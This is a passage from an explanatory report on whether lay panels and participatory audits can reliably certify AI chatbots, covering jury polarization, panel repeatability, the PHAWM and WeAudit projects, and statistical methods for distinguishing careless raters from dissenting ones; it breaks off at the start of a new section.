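Polarization can reverse a verdict even on a bounded scale. If a mean rating above 5 meant failure, four of the fifteen companies, including the maker of the wheelchair lift, would have passed on the individuals' ratings and failed on the juries'. A certifier therefore can't set a pass mark using people who rated alone and then apply it to a panel that discusses its ratings. Polarization can also widen the gap between panels. If one panel of patients leans slightly towards calling the chatbot's tone harmful and another leans slightly the other way, an hour of discussion may move them further apart and make both more certain.

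*Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* reviews two explanations, each with considerable support. People may adjust their position once they learn where others stand, to appear at least as principled or bold as the rest of the group. Or they may respond to the arguments, most of which will favour the side the group already leans towards. Sunstein and colleagues add that, for high dollar awards, arguments for a larger sum are more persuasive than those for a smaller one.

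Under the first explanation, people can shift after merely hearing one another's positions. A moderator who reads out the panel's scores before a second round of rating may therefore change the panelists' ratings without any discussion.

### Will the same panel repeat itself?

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about discussion. Their juries talked online under pseudonyms, which the researchers could change to bring the same people back together for a similar case without their realising they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. According to a summary by the legal publisher JD Supra, the experiment had 1,403 participants, and groups repeated their earlier decision about 63% of the time. When the researchers combined the votes of people who had not talked, the results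 were consistent about 46% of the time.

That result is compatible with the calculation from the Arizona juries because the two experiments measured different things. Hu and colleagues reconvened the same jury, whereas an applicant for a certificate wants to know whether a jury of other people would reach the same judgment. They also found that the consistency came partly from group polarization, in which discussion hardened the initial majority's opinion. Two juries that start with opposite majorities will therefore each repeat their own judgment and continue to disagree with each other. The comparison with votes also matters less for panels that average ratings, because one person changing their mind can flip a narrow vote but barely moves an average.

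A jury's initial majority usually prevails. *A Deliberative Democrat in the Jury Room* reports that deliberation overturns it in only about one case in ten. In the earlier example of an answer that 60% of the public would call unsafe, 73% of nine-person panels start with a majority for "unsafe". If discussion reversed one majority in ten, whichever way it leaned, 69% of panels would end at "unsafe". Two panels would then agree 57% of the time, compared with 61% if they had voted without discussion.

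### Discussion among people who label content

In content moderation, researchers have tried to use discussion only for disagreements it can settle. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate two reasons a group may be uncertain about an item. One is *ambiguity*, when individual raters are unsure, often because they lack context. The other is *disagreement*, when raters give different answers, though each may be sure.

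Their method starts with a round of rating that measures both. For ambiguous items, the organisers then add context, such as the post a comment replied to. For disputed items, a group deliberates and writes guidelines for rating them. Chen and Zhang tried this on two tasks, rating how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. The table shows the effect on the most uncertain tenth of items in each task.

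| Remedy | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Added context, most ambiguous items | 21.4% less ambiguity | 25.7% less ambiguity |
| Guidelines from discussion, most disputed items | 22.2% less disagreement | 11.2% less disagreement |

The guidelines helped half as much with toxicity as with word similarity, probably because many disputes about toxicity come from differences in values, which clearer instructions cannot remove. Applying a remedy to every item could also increase disagreement, which rose by 3.54% for toxicity when all the comments came with context. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the problem lowered both kinds of uncertainty for the items that got a remedy, but the improvement across all items was not statistically significant.

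None of these figures shows that the ratings became more accurate, since neither task has an answer key. *Venire* (2024) doesn't show this either. It tested a system that uses machine learning to guide panel reviews by online community moderators. The system made decisions more consistent, revealed hidden disagreements and helped moderators settle hard cases more confidently. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it also grows when discussion merely reinforces a group's first opinion.

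Chen and Zhang also cite earlier work in which deliberation failed because context was ambiguous or missing. A certifier should therefore give patients any missing facts before deciding whether they need to meet.

### When discussion helps a panel get it right

Discussion helps most clearly when a question has a factual answer and a member of the group knows it. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* explains that a group asked how many countries there are in Africa will tend to move towards the one or two members who know, even if they start in the minority, because they speak with confidence and can give reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also finds signs that people selectively adopt well-reasoned arguments, changing their opinions in ways that ordinary measures of polarization may miss.

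Suppose 3% of patients know the safe dose of a painkiller, perhaps because they take it themselves. A vote among twelve patients will then almost always pass the chatbot answer that recommends twice that dose. If the patients discuss the answer first, one who knows the limit could persuade the rest. About 31% of panels would include at least one such patient, so at most about 31% would catch the error.

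Discussion makes the verdict here more valid but less reliable. Two panels that only voted would nearly always agree on the wrong verdict, while two panels that talked would agree only 57% of the time, because one might have an informed member and the other might not. The certifier can get both validity and reliability by using discussion to find relevant facts. Once a patient mentions the dose limit, the certifier can check it and give it to every panel before anyone rates the answer.

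When a panel judges how harmful a blunt reply to a frightened patient is, no member holds a fact that would settle the question. The most persuasive speaker may therefore win over the group without bringing it closer to the truth.

### Standing panels that vote

Some online platforms keep standing pools of lay jurors. *Digital Jurors* (2025) examines two large Chinese social media sites, Douyin and Sina Weibo, where juries of users vote blind on moderation cases. Blind voting keeps the first few jurors from swaying the others, but it also keeps jurors from pointing out things the others may have missed.

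Kwan, Yang and Zhang studied user jurors who settle disputes on an online marketplace and may favour people like themselves. In simulations, this in-group bias affected the outcome of no more than 2% of cases under the existing voting rules. Larger panels were not an efficient way to reduce the remaining effect, which makes sense for a bias that many jurors share. The 2% figure covers only this bias, so a second jury could still reach a different verdict for other reasons.

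A panel's membership still affects its verdict when there is no discussion. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system that learns how each rater in a dataset judges comments. Users can then assemble a simulated jury and see its verdict. The diverse juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

A certifier might still prefer a panel that deliberates in the hope of gaining more public trust. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan et al. (2022) asked people about several ways of deciding whether a Facebook post should stay up. One was a "digital jury" of six randomly chosen users who received training, deliberated by video and reached a unanimous decision. Respondents considered a panel of six experts more legitimate, though it followed the same deliberative procedure. Whether respondents agreed with the decision affected perceived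 legitimacy more than who had made it.

### Counting panels instead of people

Agreement among panel members after a discussion is weak evidence that they are right or that others would agree. If twelve patients talk until they are unanimous, their percentage agreement is 100%, but the certifier still has only one panel's verdict.

If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *k* raters is only as precise as that of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent raters. Twelve raters are therefore equivalent to 3.75 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, and to fewer than two at 0.5. Adding raters helps little, because even a very large panel is never more precise than 1/ρ independent raters, which is five in the first case and two in the second.

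The simplest protection is to collect private ratings before anyone speaks and base the score on those. The certifier can then hold the discussion, collect private ratings again, and report how much they changed. If the verdict has to come from the discussion itself, the certifier needs to run other panels to see whether they reach the same verdict.

Running many comparable panels is feasible. Between July and November 2025, the British innovation charity Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services for 280 people, using the same materials, core team of facilitators and three-and-a-half-hour plan. Half the workshops were online and half in person. Nesta assigned participants to a format at random and found no evidence that it affected the quality of deliberation or how much their attitudes changed. A certifier could use the same design to measure how often separate panels reach the same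 verdict on one chatbot.

Two or three panels would not be enough to detect disagreement between panels reliably. If 30% of all possible panels would fail a chatbot, three panels chosen at random would still all pass it 34% of the time, and six would all pass it 12% of the time.

Abramson discusses Heather Gerken's 2005 argument that variation among juries is, within limits, a virtue because it checks majority rule. A group outnumbered in the population will sometimes have real influence on a particular jury. The argument works for an institution that decides thousands of cases, because minority views can prevail in some of them. But a company seeking a certificate faces only one panel, and the patients who will rely on its chatbot depend on that panel's decision. The certifier can preserve the benefit by recording and investigating dissent from every panel, without letting chance in panel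 selection decide who passes.

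## What do audits by people without AI expertise produce?

Most of the raters and jurors described above judged items that others had chosen. In a participatory audit, participants also decide what could go wrong with a system and how to check for it. Studies so far show that participants notice harms missing from developers' plans and from published lists of AI harms. They find it much harder to design tests for those harms, and researchers have not yet shown that a second group would identify the same harms.

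### The Glasgow project

The free tool released in February 2026 comes from Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a £3.5 million project led by the University of Glasgow. Seven universities and 28 partner organisations take part. The project began in May 2024 and will run until spring 2028. Its researchers study AI in health, media content and cultural heritage, as well as Wikipedia articles written jointly by people and AI.

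As the University of Glasgow describes it, an audit with the tool has four stages:

1. The organisation that starts the audit describes its AI system in plain language.
2. It invites users of the system and people affected by its decisions.
3. Each participant identifies good and bad impacts, creates ways to measure them, and assesses whether the system meets the resulting criteria.
4. The organisation collects the results and plans what to change.

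An audit by people without AI expertise suits an organisation that wants to improve its own system or check one before buying it. It is less suitable for certification, because the organisation being audited may choose the auditors and decide what to do about their findings. Participants also set their own criteria, so twelve patients could each fail a medicine chatbot for a different reason, and another group might test it for something else.

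In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, PHAWM researchers O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson use the word "event" instead of "harm", which they consider too subjective. An event can be positive or negative, and auditors assess how likely and how large it is. They follow a branching diagram that starts with whether the system predicts something or generates content, and how much of its workings they can see. The researchers want the method to be repeatable, but two panels could follow every step of the diagram and still name different events.

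### What would PHAWM certify?

The Digital Humanities Institute's *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies* lists "a new certification framework for participatory AI auditing" among the project's aims. That wording fits a certificate for audits or auditors better than one for AI systems. But in 2025 Di Campli San Vito and colleagues wrote of influencing certification frameworks "for AI solutions", which suggests that AI systems would be certified, possibly under other bodies' schemes. The Scottish AI Alliance, which supports the project, says only that efforts will be made to create a framework.

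In February 2026, the University of Glasgow said the PHAWM team was still developing training and "support for certification". Training seems further along. The Data Lab, a Scottish innovation centre, is helping to distribute training toolkits, and One HealthTech's two-hour workshop *Building Trustworthy AI* introduced people to the tool in Edinburgh in June 2026. It is unclear from these announcements what PHAWM would certify.

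How much reliability the project needs depends on whether it certifies audits, auditors or systems. A certificate for an audit would show that the organisers followed the method, even if every participant failed the system. A certificate for an auditor would show that a person is skilled, as existing professional credentials do. Only a certificate for the system would show patients that their chatbot had met a standard, and it would require a repeatable verdict.

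### Finding impacts and measuring them

PHAWM's main published study is *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026). In its workshops, 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents examined two systems. SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. The School Attachment Monitor is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

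The participants easily identified potential problems, including some that the developers seemed not to have considered. They also gave examples of impacts that current classifications of AI risks and harms leave out. A certifier who gave patients only a standard list of harms to tick would probably have missed these impacts. But participants were predicting what the systems might do, so the study cannot show how many of the impacts would occur.

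They also wanted the audit to cover benefits, which the researchers had not originally planned. This helps explain why they found pass or fail too narrow. A system that finds some patients earlier but overlooks others is hard to classify as either.

The University of Glasgow reports that people without AI expertise struggled to decide on their own how to measure the impacts, but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of existing measures.

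For the SPARRA workshops, described in a 2025 account, researchers chose 12 people from 96 applicants, giving priority to marginalised groups, and met them for three two-hour sessions. The harm participants ranked highest was inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources. To measure it, they proposed comparing these patients' average SPARRA score with everyone else's, using income or employment to tell the groups apart. But SPARRA does not use that information, and the underlying data do not include it.

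Even with the data, the comparison would not measure accuracy. Suppose 20% of patients with few resources will need emergency admission, compared with 10% of other patients. A system that gave both groups an average risk of 15% would pass the participants' test despite understating the risk to patients with few resources, while a system that gave the correct averages would fail. To detect the harm, a certifier would have to compare predicted with actual admissions in each group.

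The participants had named a plausible and serious harm, but the harmful system could have passed their test while the accurate one failed. A certifier could ask a statistician to design the test and then ask the participants whether it measures the harm that worried them.

### A fault that the auditors missed

In another PHAWM study, the researchers planted a fault. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops in which a total of 21 people audited a search engine for Wikipedia articles. Participants first used a simple ranking program that matches keywords, then an AI program that takes meaning into account.

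When participants searched for "famous doctor", they noticed that most of the doctors in the results were men and many were European. The AI program still got a perfect score on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, which shows that a technical score can hide this kind of problem.

For the last task, the researchers inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into the title and summary of one person's biography. The change moved the biography from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The researchers showed participants only five results, to make the misplaced one easier to spot. The participants still accepted the ranking at first, and became suspicious only after the facilitators repeatedly asked them to look more closely.

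Rezk and colleagues think the AI program's earlier success had made participants less critical. Practice with one kind of problem may also have contributed. At the start of each workshop, the organisers had shown a search for "chemist" that returned few women or people from ethnic minorities. Participants then found the same kind of problem among the doctors but missed a different kind in the painkiller results. No comparison group saw the altered results first, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

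In a real audit, the facilitators would not know where the fault was, so they could not keep steering people towards it. A certifier therefore cannot treat a participatory audit that finds no manipulation as evidence that there is none.

### From a user's report to a company's decision

WeAudit, a platform from Carnegie Mellon University, lets people compare the outputs of generative AI systems and report what seems harmful or biased. According to the Block Center for Technology and Society's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, it gives users more room to reflect than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in most chatbots. The researchers argue that a few experts can't anticipate every use of generative AI, from bedtime stories to slide decks. Their preliminary findings suggest that non-experts are good at spotting problems because they know these uses well.

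The team is also exploring rewards modelled on "bug bounties", which technology companies pay to people who find security flaws. Unlike most bug bounties, these would not require technical training.

Someone at the company still has to decide what to do with each report. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) examined that step for a system in which AI helps people audit other AI. Four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce described their usual methods, tried one or two attacks themselves, and worked through records from earlier audits. The researchers asked how practitioners interpret and verify such records, and what else they need to know before acting on them. With only four participants from one industry, the study can reveal gaps in a report but can't show how often companies would act on one.

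A certifier could do little with a patient's complaint that the medicine chatbot gave bad advice about tablets. The certifier would need the patient's exact question, the chatbot's answer, the version of the chatbot and the reason the advice was dangerous, so that somebody else could check the finding.

### 110 auditors of public services

The largest of these studies had people work alone. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people recruited online to evaluate descriptions of AI systems in public services, such as one that allocates housing funds and another that looks for immigration fraud. Each person judged up to three of the 13 scenarios. Before starting, participants watched a short video about bias in AI, passed a two-question test, and saw how a fictional social worker would audit a hiring system.

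Participants in a study by Jackson and colleagues rated how risky a mistake by each AI system would be, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Immigration fraud detection had the highest average, 4.34, and a system for managing renewable energy had the lowest, 3.13. The researchers conclude that people without AI expertise can distinguish high-risk from low-risk systems.

That holds for the extremes, but the evidence is weaker in between. The researchers compared the ratings with severity scores from 1 to 5. They call these scores expert-coded, but they assigned them themselves. The average rating rose by only 0.14 for each extra point of severity. Participants gave a system for evaluating teaching materials an average of 4.00, although the researchers had given it the lowest severity score. Housing allocation had the highest severity score but an average rating of only 3.86. Either the participants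 or the researchers could be right about these cases.

The differences between raters matter more for certification. The scenarios explained 11% of the total variation in ratings, and about 37% of the remainder came from some people giving consistently higher ratings than others. Jackson and colleagues regard these stable differences as a sign of "principled subjectivity", meaning that auditors apply their own values consistently, but a certifier would see them as differences in strictness.

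By a rough estimate from the published figures, two separate panels of twelve would typically differ by about 0.4 points on the same scenario. Both would almost certainly rate immigration fraud detection as riskier than managing renewable energy. But nine of the twelve scenarios with published averages had averages between 3.61 and 4.00, so the two panels could easily rank those nine differently.

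Participants also chose from a list the groups that each system might harm. In 81.5% of cases they picked at least one group the researchers had expected, but on average they picked only 51.6% of the expected groups. They recognised risks to ethnic minorities far more often than risks to parents.

### Coverage and repeatability

An audit can succeed in two ways. *Coverage* is the share of a system's real harms that a group finds. *Repeatability* here is the extent to which another group would find the same harms.

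Coverage improves as a panel grows. If each person independently has a probability *p* of noticing a harm, the chance that at least one of *n* people notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the groups in Jackson and colleagues' study.

| Group at risk | Share of individual responses that identified it | At least one of 3 people | At least one of 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
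| Gender | 50% | 88% | over 99% |
| Age | 43% | 81% | over 99% |
| Parental status | 29% | 64% | 98% |

These figures overstate how well the panel did, because someone who ticked every group on the list would have perfect coverage. Participants did tick some groups that the researchers had not expected in any scenario, such as veterans. These may have been careless answers or real risks that the researchers had overlooked. The Digital Humanities Institute names the lack of an objective standard as one of PHAWM's main challenges, and without one nobody can measure coverage properly.

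A varied panel is more likely to find harms that few people are in a position to see. Suppose one carer in five would notice that the medicine chatbot relies on its users being able to read small print, and nobody else would. A panel of twelve with no carers would miss the problem, while a panel of twelve that included three carers would have a 49% chance of finding it.

The same variety can make the findings less repeatable. Suppose the chatbot has 20 real harms and each patient has a 5% chance of noticing any one of them. Two panels of twelve patients would each find about nine harms, but only about four would be on both lists. Together they would find about 14, so the second panel would be worth recruiting. But if the certifier failed any chatbot in which a panel found ten or more harms, 44% of panels would fail this one, and two panels would reach the same verdict only about half the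 time.

None of the PHAWM studies measured repeatability. Rezk and colleagues came closest, since their three workshops used the same tasks, but they combined the results into one list of impacts and didn't report how much the three lists overlapped. They found that participants in all three workshops wanted similar things from search results, such as relevance and freedom from bias. Jackson and colleagues measured whether individuals were consistent across scenarios, not whether a second panel would agree with the first. The Block Center's account of WeAudit doesn't mention a repeatability test either.

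Comparing the findings of two panels would be inexpensive. The panels would audit the same system separately, and someone who did not know which panel had written which report would match up their findings. The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many harms remain undiscovered, using the method biologists use to estimate fish populations from two catches. If each panel listed nine harms and four were on both lists, the estimated total would be 9 × 9 / 4, or about 20. The panels would have found 14 of these, leaving about 6 undiscovered. The estimate is too low if some harms are much harder to notice than others, and it leaves out any that no patient could recognise, such as an obscure drug interaction.

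A certifier can also use findings that are not repeatable. Once it confirms that a harm is real, it can add a test for that harm to the standard that every later applicant must meet. Chance then affects when the test is added, but not which later applicants must pass it.

### The case for lay auditors beyond accuracy

Lay people who have to live with a system's decisions arguably have a right to influence it through participatory audits, even if their judgments are inaccurate or inconsistent, just as citizens may vote without proving that they understand economics. The 17 participants in PHAWM's workshops felt strongly that affected people should take part from the design stage. They also wanted to know who was running the audit.

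Lived experience helps people define harm as well as find it. Jackson and colleagues argue that a good auditor reveals conflicts between values as well as errors. Nearly three quarters of their participants rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data to be fair, and 87% thought it should sometimes take people's backgrounds into account. An engineer who defined fairness as ignoring background would measure something most of these participants did not want.

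But this argument supports giving affected people power over the standard much more than it supports a verdict that depends on which twelve of them attended. A small panel also cannot easily claim to speak for everyone affected. Rezk and colleagues, for example, recruited through posters and mailing lists on a university campus, and most of their participants were students or worked in research or education.

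Supporters also hope participation will increase public trust. Jackson and colleagues suggest it may, but did not test this. Respondents to the earlier survey about Facebook posts considered expert panels more legitimate than lay ones. Greater trust would be harmful if the system were untrustworthy.

### Burden, pay and publicity

Critics worry that participatory audits shift work from companies to the public. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, objects that crowdsourced audits leave individual users to investigate a system and build a case, often without the technical knowledge to do so. Such audits can also exclude vulnerable people who have little access to digital technology, although they may be most at risk.

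The Block Center warns that relying on volunteers could exploit unpaid labour. PHAWM paid its SPARRA participants £40 for each two-hour workshop, or £1,240 for all 31 attendances. That is little compared with the cost of running the workshops, so a certifier would find it hard to justify not paying. Payment probably also helps with recruitment. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes the difficulty of attracting non-experts to AI workshops without money or institutional support, whereas PHAWM had eight applicants for each place.

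Companies could also use the audits as advertising. Di Campli San Vito has called participatory auditing "a potential new selling point for AI", because a diverse group would have vetted the application from the start, making it "much safer and more reliable". The workshops did not test that claim, since nobody compared the safety of audited and unaudited systems. O'Hara and colleagues say they designed their method to avoid "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people for appearances and then ignores them.

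PHAWM's four stages would allow a company to advertise that patients had audited its medicine chatbot without mentioning that most of them had failed it. A certifier could prevent this by allowing the claim only if the company also publishes who took part, what they found and which problems it has not fixed.

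## How can a poor rater be told from one who disagrees?

A rater may disagree with the rest of a panel out of carelessness or because they have a different view of harm. To tell which, a certifier has to check whether the rater gets clear cases right, gives the same answer when shown the same case again, and can explain the ratings that others reject. Most statistical methods for finding bad raters check none of these things and treat disagreement as error.

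Suppose two of the twelve patients each mark as harmful ten of the chatbot's answers that everyone else passed. One clicked through without reading. The other cares for her mother, who has poor eyesight, and marked every answer that relies on the small print of a leaflet. Both have the same low agreement with the rest of the panel, so a certifier that drops the two patients who agree least would lose the only person who noticed a real problem.

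The certifier might not realise its mistake, because the panel would look better afterwards. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013) that removing the biggest outlier always raises agreement, however good that person's work was. A certifier that keeps removing outliers to raise agreement therefore has no natural point at which to stop until one rater is left.

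### Test items with known answers

A *gold item* is a test item with an agreed rating. A certifier can put gold items in a *qualification test* that patients must pass before they start rating, or hide them among the chatbot's real answers to check that patients are still paying attention. For the medicine chatbot, one gold item could be an answer that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller.

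The wrong candidates sometimes pass or fail a qualification test, as they do in professional examinations. The table shows how often candidates would pass if they had to get 80% of the items right.

| Candidate's true accuracy | Passes with 20 items (16 right) | Passes with 100 items (80 right) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | over 99% |

If half of the applicants are right 70% of the time and the other half 90%, about one in five of those who pass the short test will come from the weaker half. A candidate who scores 16 out of 20 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%.

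The mix of items matters as much as their number. If 16 of the 20 gold items are safe, a patient who marks everything as safe will pass without reading any of them. The certifier can prevent this by using ten harmful and ten safe items and setting a separate pass mark for each kind.

A badly chosen test also screens out raters who disagree. Suppose five of the 20 gold items are blunt replies that the certifier's staff consider safe. A patient who thinks bluntness harms frightened people will get all five "wrong". She can score at most 15, so she fails even if she spots every dangerous dose. The test can also change the panel's ethnic make-up. If some ethnic groups flag more outputs than others, as Niu and colleagues found, an answer key written by lenient staff will exclude more people from the stricter groups.

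Gold items should therefore have answers that follow from a fact, such as a dose limit, or from the written standard if the panel has to apply one. The certifier cannot use gold items when it wants patients' own views about tone.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Statisticians can estimate how accurate raters are even when nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known method, which was designed to measure errors in patients' medical records. For a yes-or-no question, it estimates the share of harmful items each rater catches and the share of safe items they wrongly flag. Calculating these shares requires the right answers, but working out the right answers requires knowing how accurate each rater is. The method therefore guesses one, uses it to estimate the other,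 and repeats.

Suppose three patients, Ana, Ben and Cleo, judge 100 of the chatbot's answers as follows.

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | harmful | 10 |
| harmful | harmful | safe | 7 |
| harmful | safe | harmful | 4 |
| safe | harmful | harmful | 4 |
| harmful | safe | safe | 5 |
| safe | harmful | safe | 5 |
| safe | safe | harmful | 26 |
| safe | safe | safe | 39 |

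1. **Start with the majority vote as a provisional answer key.** It labels 25 answers harmful and 75 safe.
2. **Compare each patient with the key.** Ana marked 21 of the 25 harmful answers as harmful (84%) and 5 of the 75 safe ones (7%). Ben's figures are the same. Cleo marked 18 of the 25 (72%) and 26 of the 75 (35%).
3. **Use these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be harmful.** Take the four answers that Ana and Cleo called harmful and Ben called safe. If such an answer is harmful, the probability of those three marks is 0.84 × 0.16 × 0.72 = 0.097. If it is safe, the probability is 0.067 × 0.933 × 0.347 = 0.022. Since a quarter of all answers are harmful according to the key, the two possibilities have weights of 0.25 × 0.097 = 0.024 and 0.75 × 0.022 = 0.016. The answer therefore has a 60% chance of being harmful.
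4. **Recalculate the patients' rates with the new probabilities.** Each of those four answers now counts as 0.6 of a harmful answer and 0.4 of a safe one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In the end, Ana and Ben each catch 89% of harmful answers and flag 10% of safe ones. Cleo catches 60% and flags 40%, so her marks carry little information. The four disputed answers have only a 31% chance of being harmful, so the method labels them safe even though the majority called them harmful.

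This method is fairer to strict raters than counting agreements. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, explain that a biased rater can agree poorly with others and still provide a lot of information. If a patient flags far too many answers but never misses a harmful one, an answer she marks "safe" is almost certainly safe. The method gives no weight to a rater whose marks are unrelated to the answers, so the certifier doesn't need to remove anyone.

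The method assumes that raters behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent given the true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. If all three patients miss the same overdose, the method will label the answer safe with high confidence.

Hovy and colleagues designed a simpler related model, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), to detect guessing. It assumes that on each item a rater either tries and gives the correct label, or guesses and picks labels at fixed personal rates regardless of the item. MACE estimates how often each rater tries. If a patient says "safe" as often when everyone else sees a danger as when nobody else does, guessing explains her labels better than trying does.

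On three language tasks with known answers, Hovy and colleagues found that MACE's estimates of raters' reliability correlated with their real accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. Raters' average kappa with one another correlated less well, at between 0.13 and 0.80. But MACE doesn't model raters who try but get the answer wrong, which its designers acknowledge is unrealistic. A patient who reads an answer carefully but doesn't know the dose limit would look like someone who guessed.

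### When a minority looks like a mistake

Both methods assume that every item has one right answer. Suppose three of the twelve patients are carers, and all three object to the same ten answers about small print. The other nine patients outvote them, so either method will usually label those answers safe and count ten errors against each carer. Their estimated accuracy falls as they object more consistently.

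Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this situation with 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that held a different view on some items. As the share of divisive items grew, the Dawid-Skene method and MACE stayed accurate about the majority's view but got steadily worse at recovering the minority's. NUTMEG, their own method, estimates a separate right answer for each group. Its estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

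The simulated minority was an easy case because its members all shared one opinion and the researchers knew who they were. When Ivey and colleagues used demographic groups in real ratings of offensiveness, their method did not significantly improve the results. That fits the evidence that demographics explain little of the disagreement about harm. A certifier could use the method only if it knew which division among raters mattered, and that may be something few certifiers would think to record, such as whether a rater looks after someone with poor eyesight.

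Real data also show how often filters remove the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 123 people who originally rated the DICES chatbot conversations, including the 19 whom the DICES researchers had excluded as careless. The study ranked all 123 separately by MACE, average kappa, and CrowdTruth, an agreement score that allows for ambiguous items. It then removed the lowest-ranked raters and checked who they were.

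Filtering raters by MACE or kappa identified careless ones best when it removed only the bottom 2 to 4%. Beyond about 5%, the filters increasingly removed people who merely disagreed, and the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters. In a second dataset, a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their working conditions, no filter ever classified people more accurately than removing nobody.

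This is partly because the filters look for the wrong behaviour. Most of the careless raters were indistinguishable from careful ones, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly instead of answering at random. On subjective questions, someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with others fairly well. Fleisig and colleagues found only two suitable datasets, and the original researchers may have misjudged some of the raters they labelled careless. Still, 5% of a panel of twelve is less than one person, so these results give a certifier no reason to remove any patient for disagreement alone.

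The certifier can learn more by checking whether dissenting raters flag the same answers. If three raters each flagged ten of the 100 answers at random, the expected number of answers flagged by all three would be 0.1. If all three flag the same ten, they are clearly responding to something in those answers rather than guessing, though they could share a misunderstanding.

### Correcting for strictness instead of excluding people

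The *many-facet Rasch model* estimates how harmful each item is and how strict each rater is at the same time. With a yes-or-no question, it has this form, where *p* is the probability that a rater calls an item harmful:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = harmfulness of the item + strictness of the rater − difficulty of the question

Difficulty is higher for questions that people rarely answer yes to, such as whether a comment calls for genocide. On scales with more than two levels, the model adds a term for each step. Researchers using this model will often subtract the rater's "severity", which is higher for people who are *less* likely to call something hateful and so is the reverse of strictness.

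Suppose the only question has a difficulty of 0, and all of the chatbot's answers have a harmfulness of −1.2. A patient of average strictness, 0, would mark 23% of them as harmful. A panel whose members all have a strictness of 0.5 would mark 33%. With a limit of 25%, the strict panel would fail a chatbot that average patients would pass. A certifier that knows how strict the panel is can convert the 33% to 23% without excluding anyone.

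A certifier can measure how strict each rater is only if raters judge some of the same items. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 crowdworkers rate 50,070 online comments. Each person rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set that ran from supportive to genocidal. Four people rated each ordinary comment, so shared comments linked all the raters, directly or through other raters. The researchers could therefore tell a strict rater from one who happened to get hateful comments. Their estimates of strictness had a reliability of 0.94.

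The model also identifies erratic raters by comparing each mark with what the rater's strictness predicts. Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of calling an overdose harmful. If she does, the squared error divided by its expected variance is 0.05² / (0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.05. If she marks it harmless, the figure is 0.95² / (0.95 × 0.05), which is 19. Over many marks, these figures should average about 1. Strict and lenient patients can both average about 1, while someone who passes overdoses and flags harmless greetings will average much higher.

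Kennedy and colleagues used statistics of this kind to remove poor raters. They argue that raters need to be consistent with themselves, and that two people of very different strictness should give different answers. Self-consistency is a better test than agreement with other raters, but it can miss a careless rater who marks every answer as safe, because that rater looks extremely lenient rather than erratic. The careless raters who stood out in the DICES data tended to behave this way.

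The carer poses the opposite problem. If she is strict about small print but average about everything else, a single strictness score cannot describe her, and her marks will look erratic. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) allows for such differences by fitting a separate model for each social group mentioned in the posts, so each rater gets eight scores. A certifier could likewise estimate strictness about tone and about doses separately, though it would need more marks from each patient.

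A certifier could also ask raters to explain their scores. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* describes trainees learning to rate aircrews, several of whom scored particular crews inconsistently. It recommends giving those raters feedback and, just as importantly, hearing their reasons.

Poor fit can also come from the questionnaire. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the same ten questions about hateful comments. The models agreed well on the question about violence, with an alpha of 0.758, but their use of the five response options did not follow the intended order. Human raters had similar trouble earlier with the question about genocide, and the researchers reduced its five options to two. If many patients' answers fit poorly on one question, a certifier should rewrite the question before concluding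 that the patients are poor raters.

Correcting for strictness also involves a value judgment, because it treats the average rater as the right standard and any departure from it as a personal habit. If most patients are too relaxed about drug interactions, the correction will pull the ratings of the few cautious ones towards the mistaken average. It is better suited to differences in how people use a scale than to differences in what they know.

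### Checks that need no right answer

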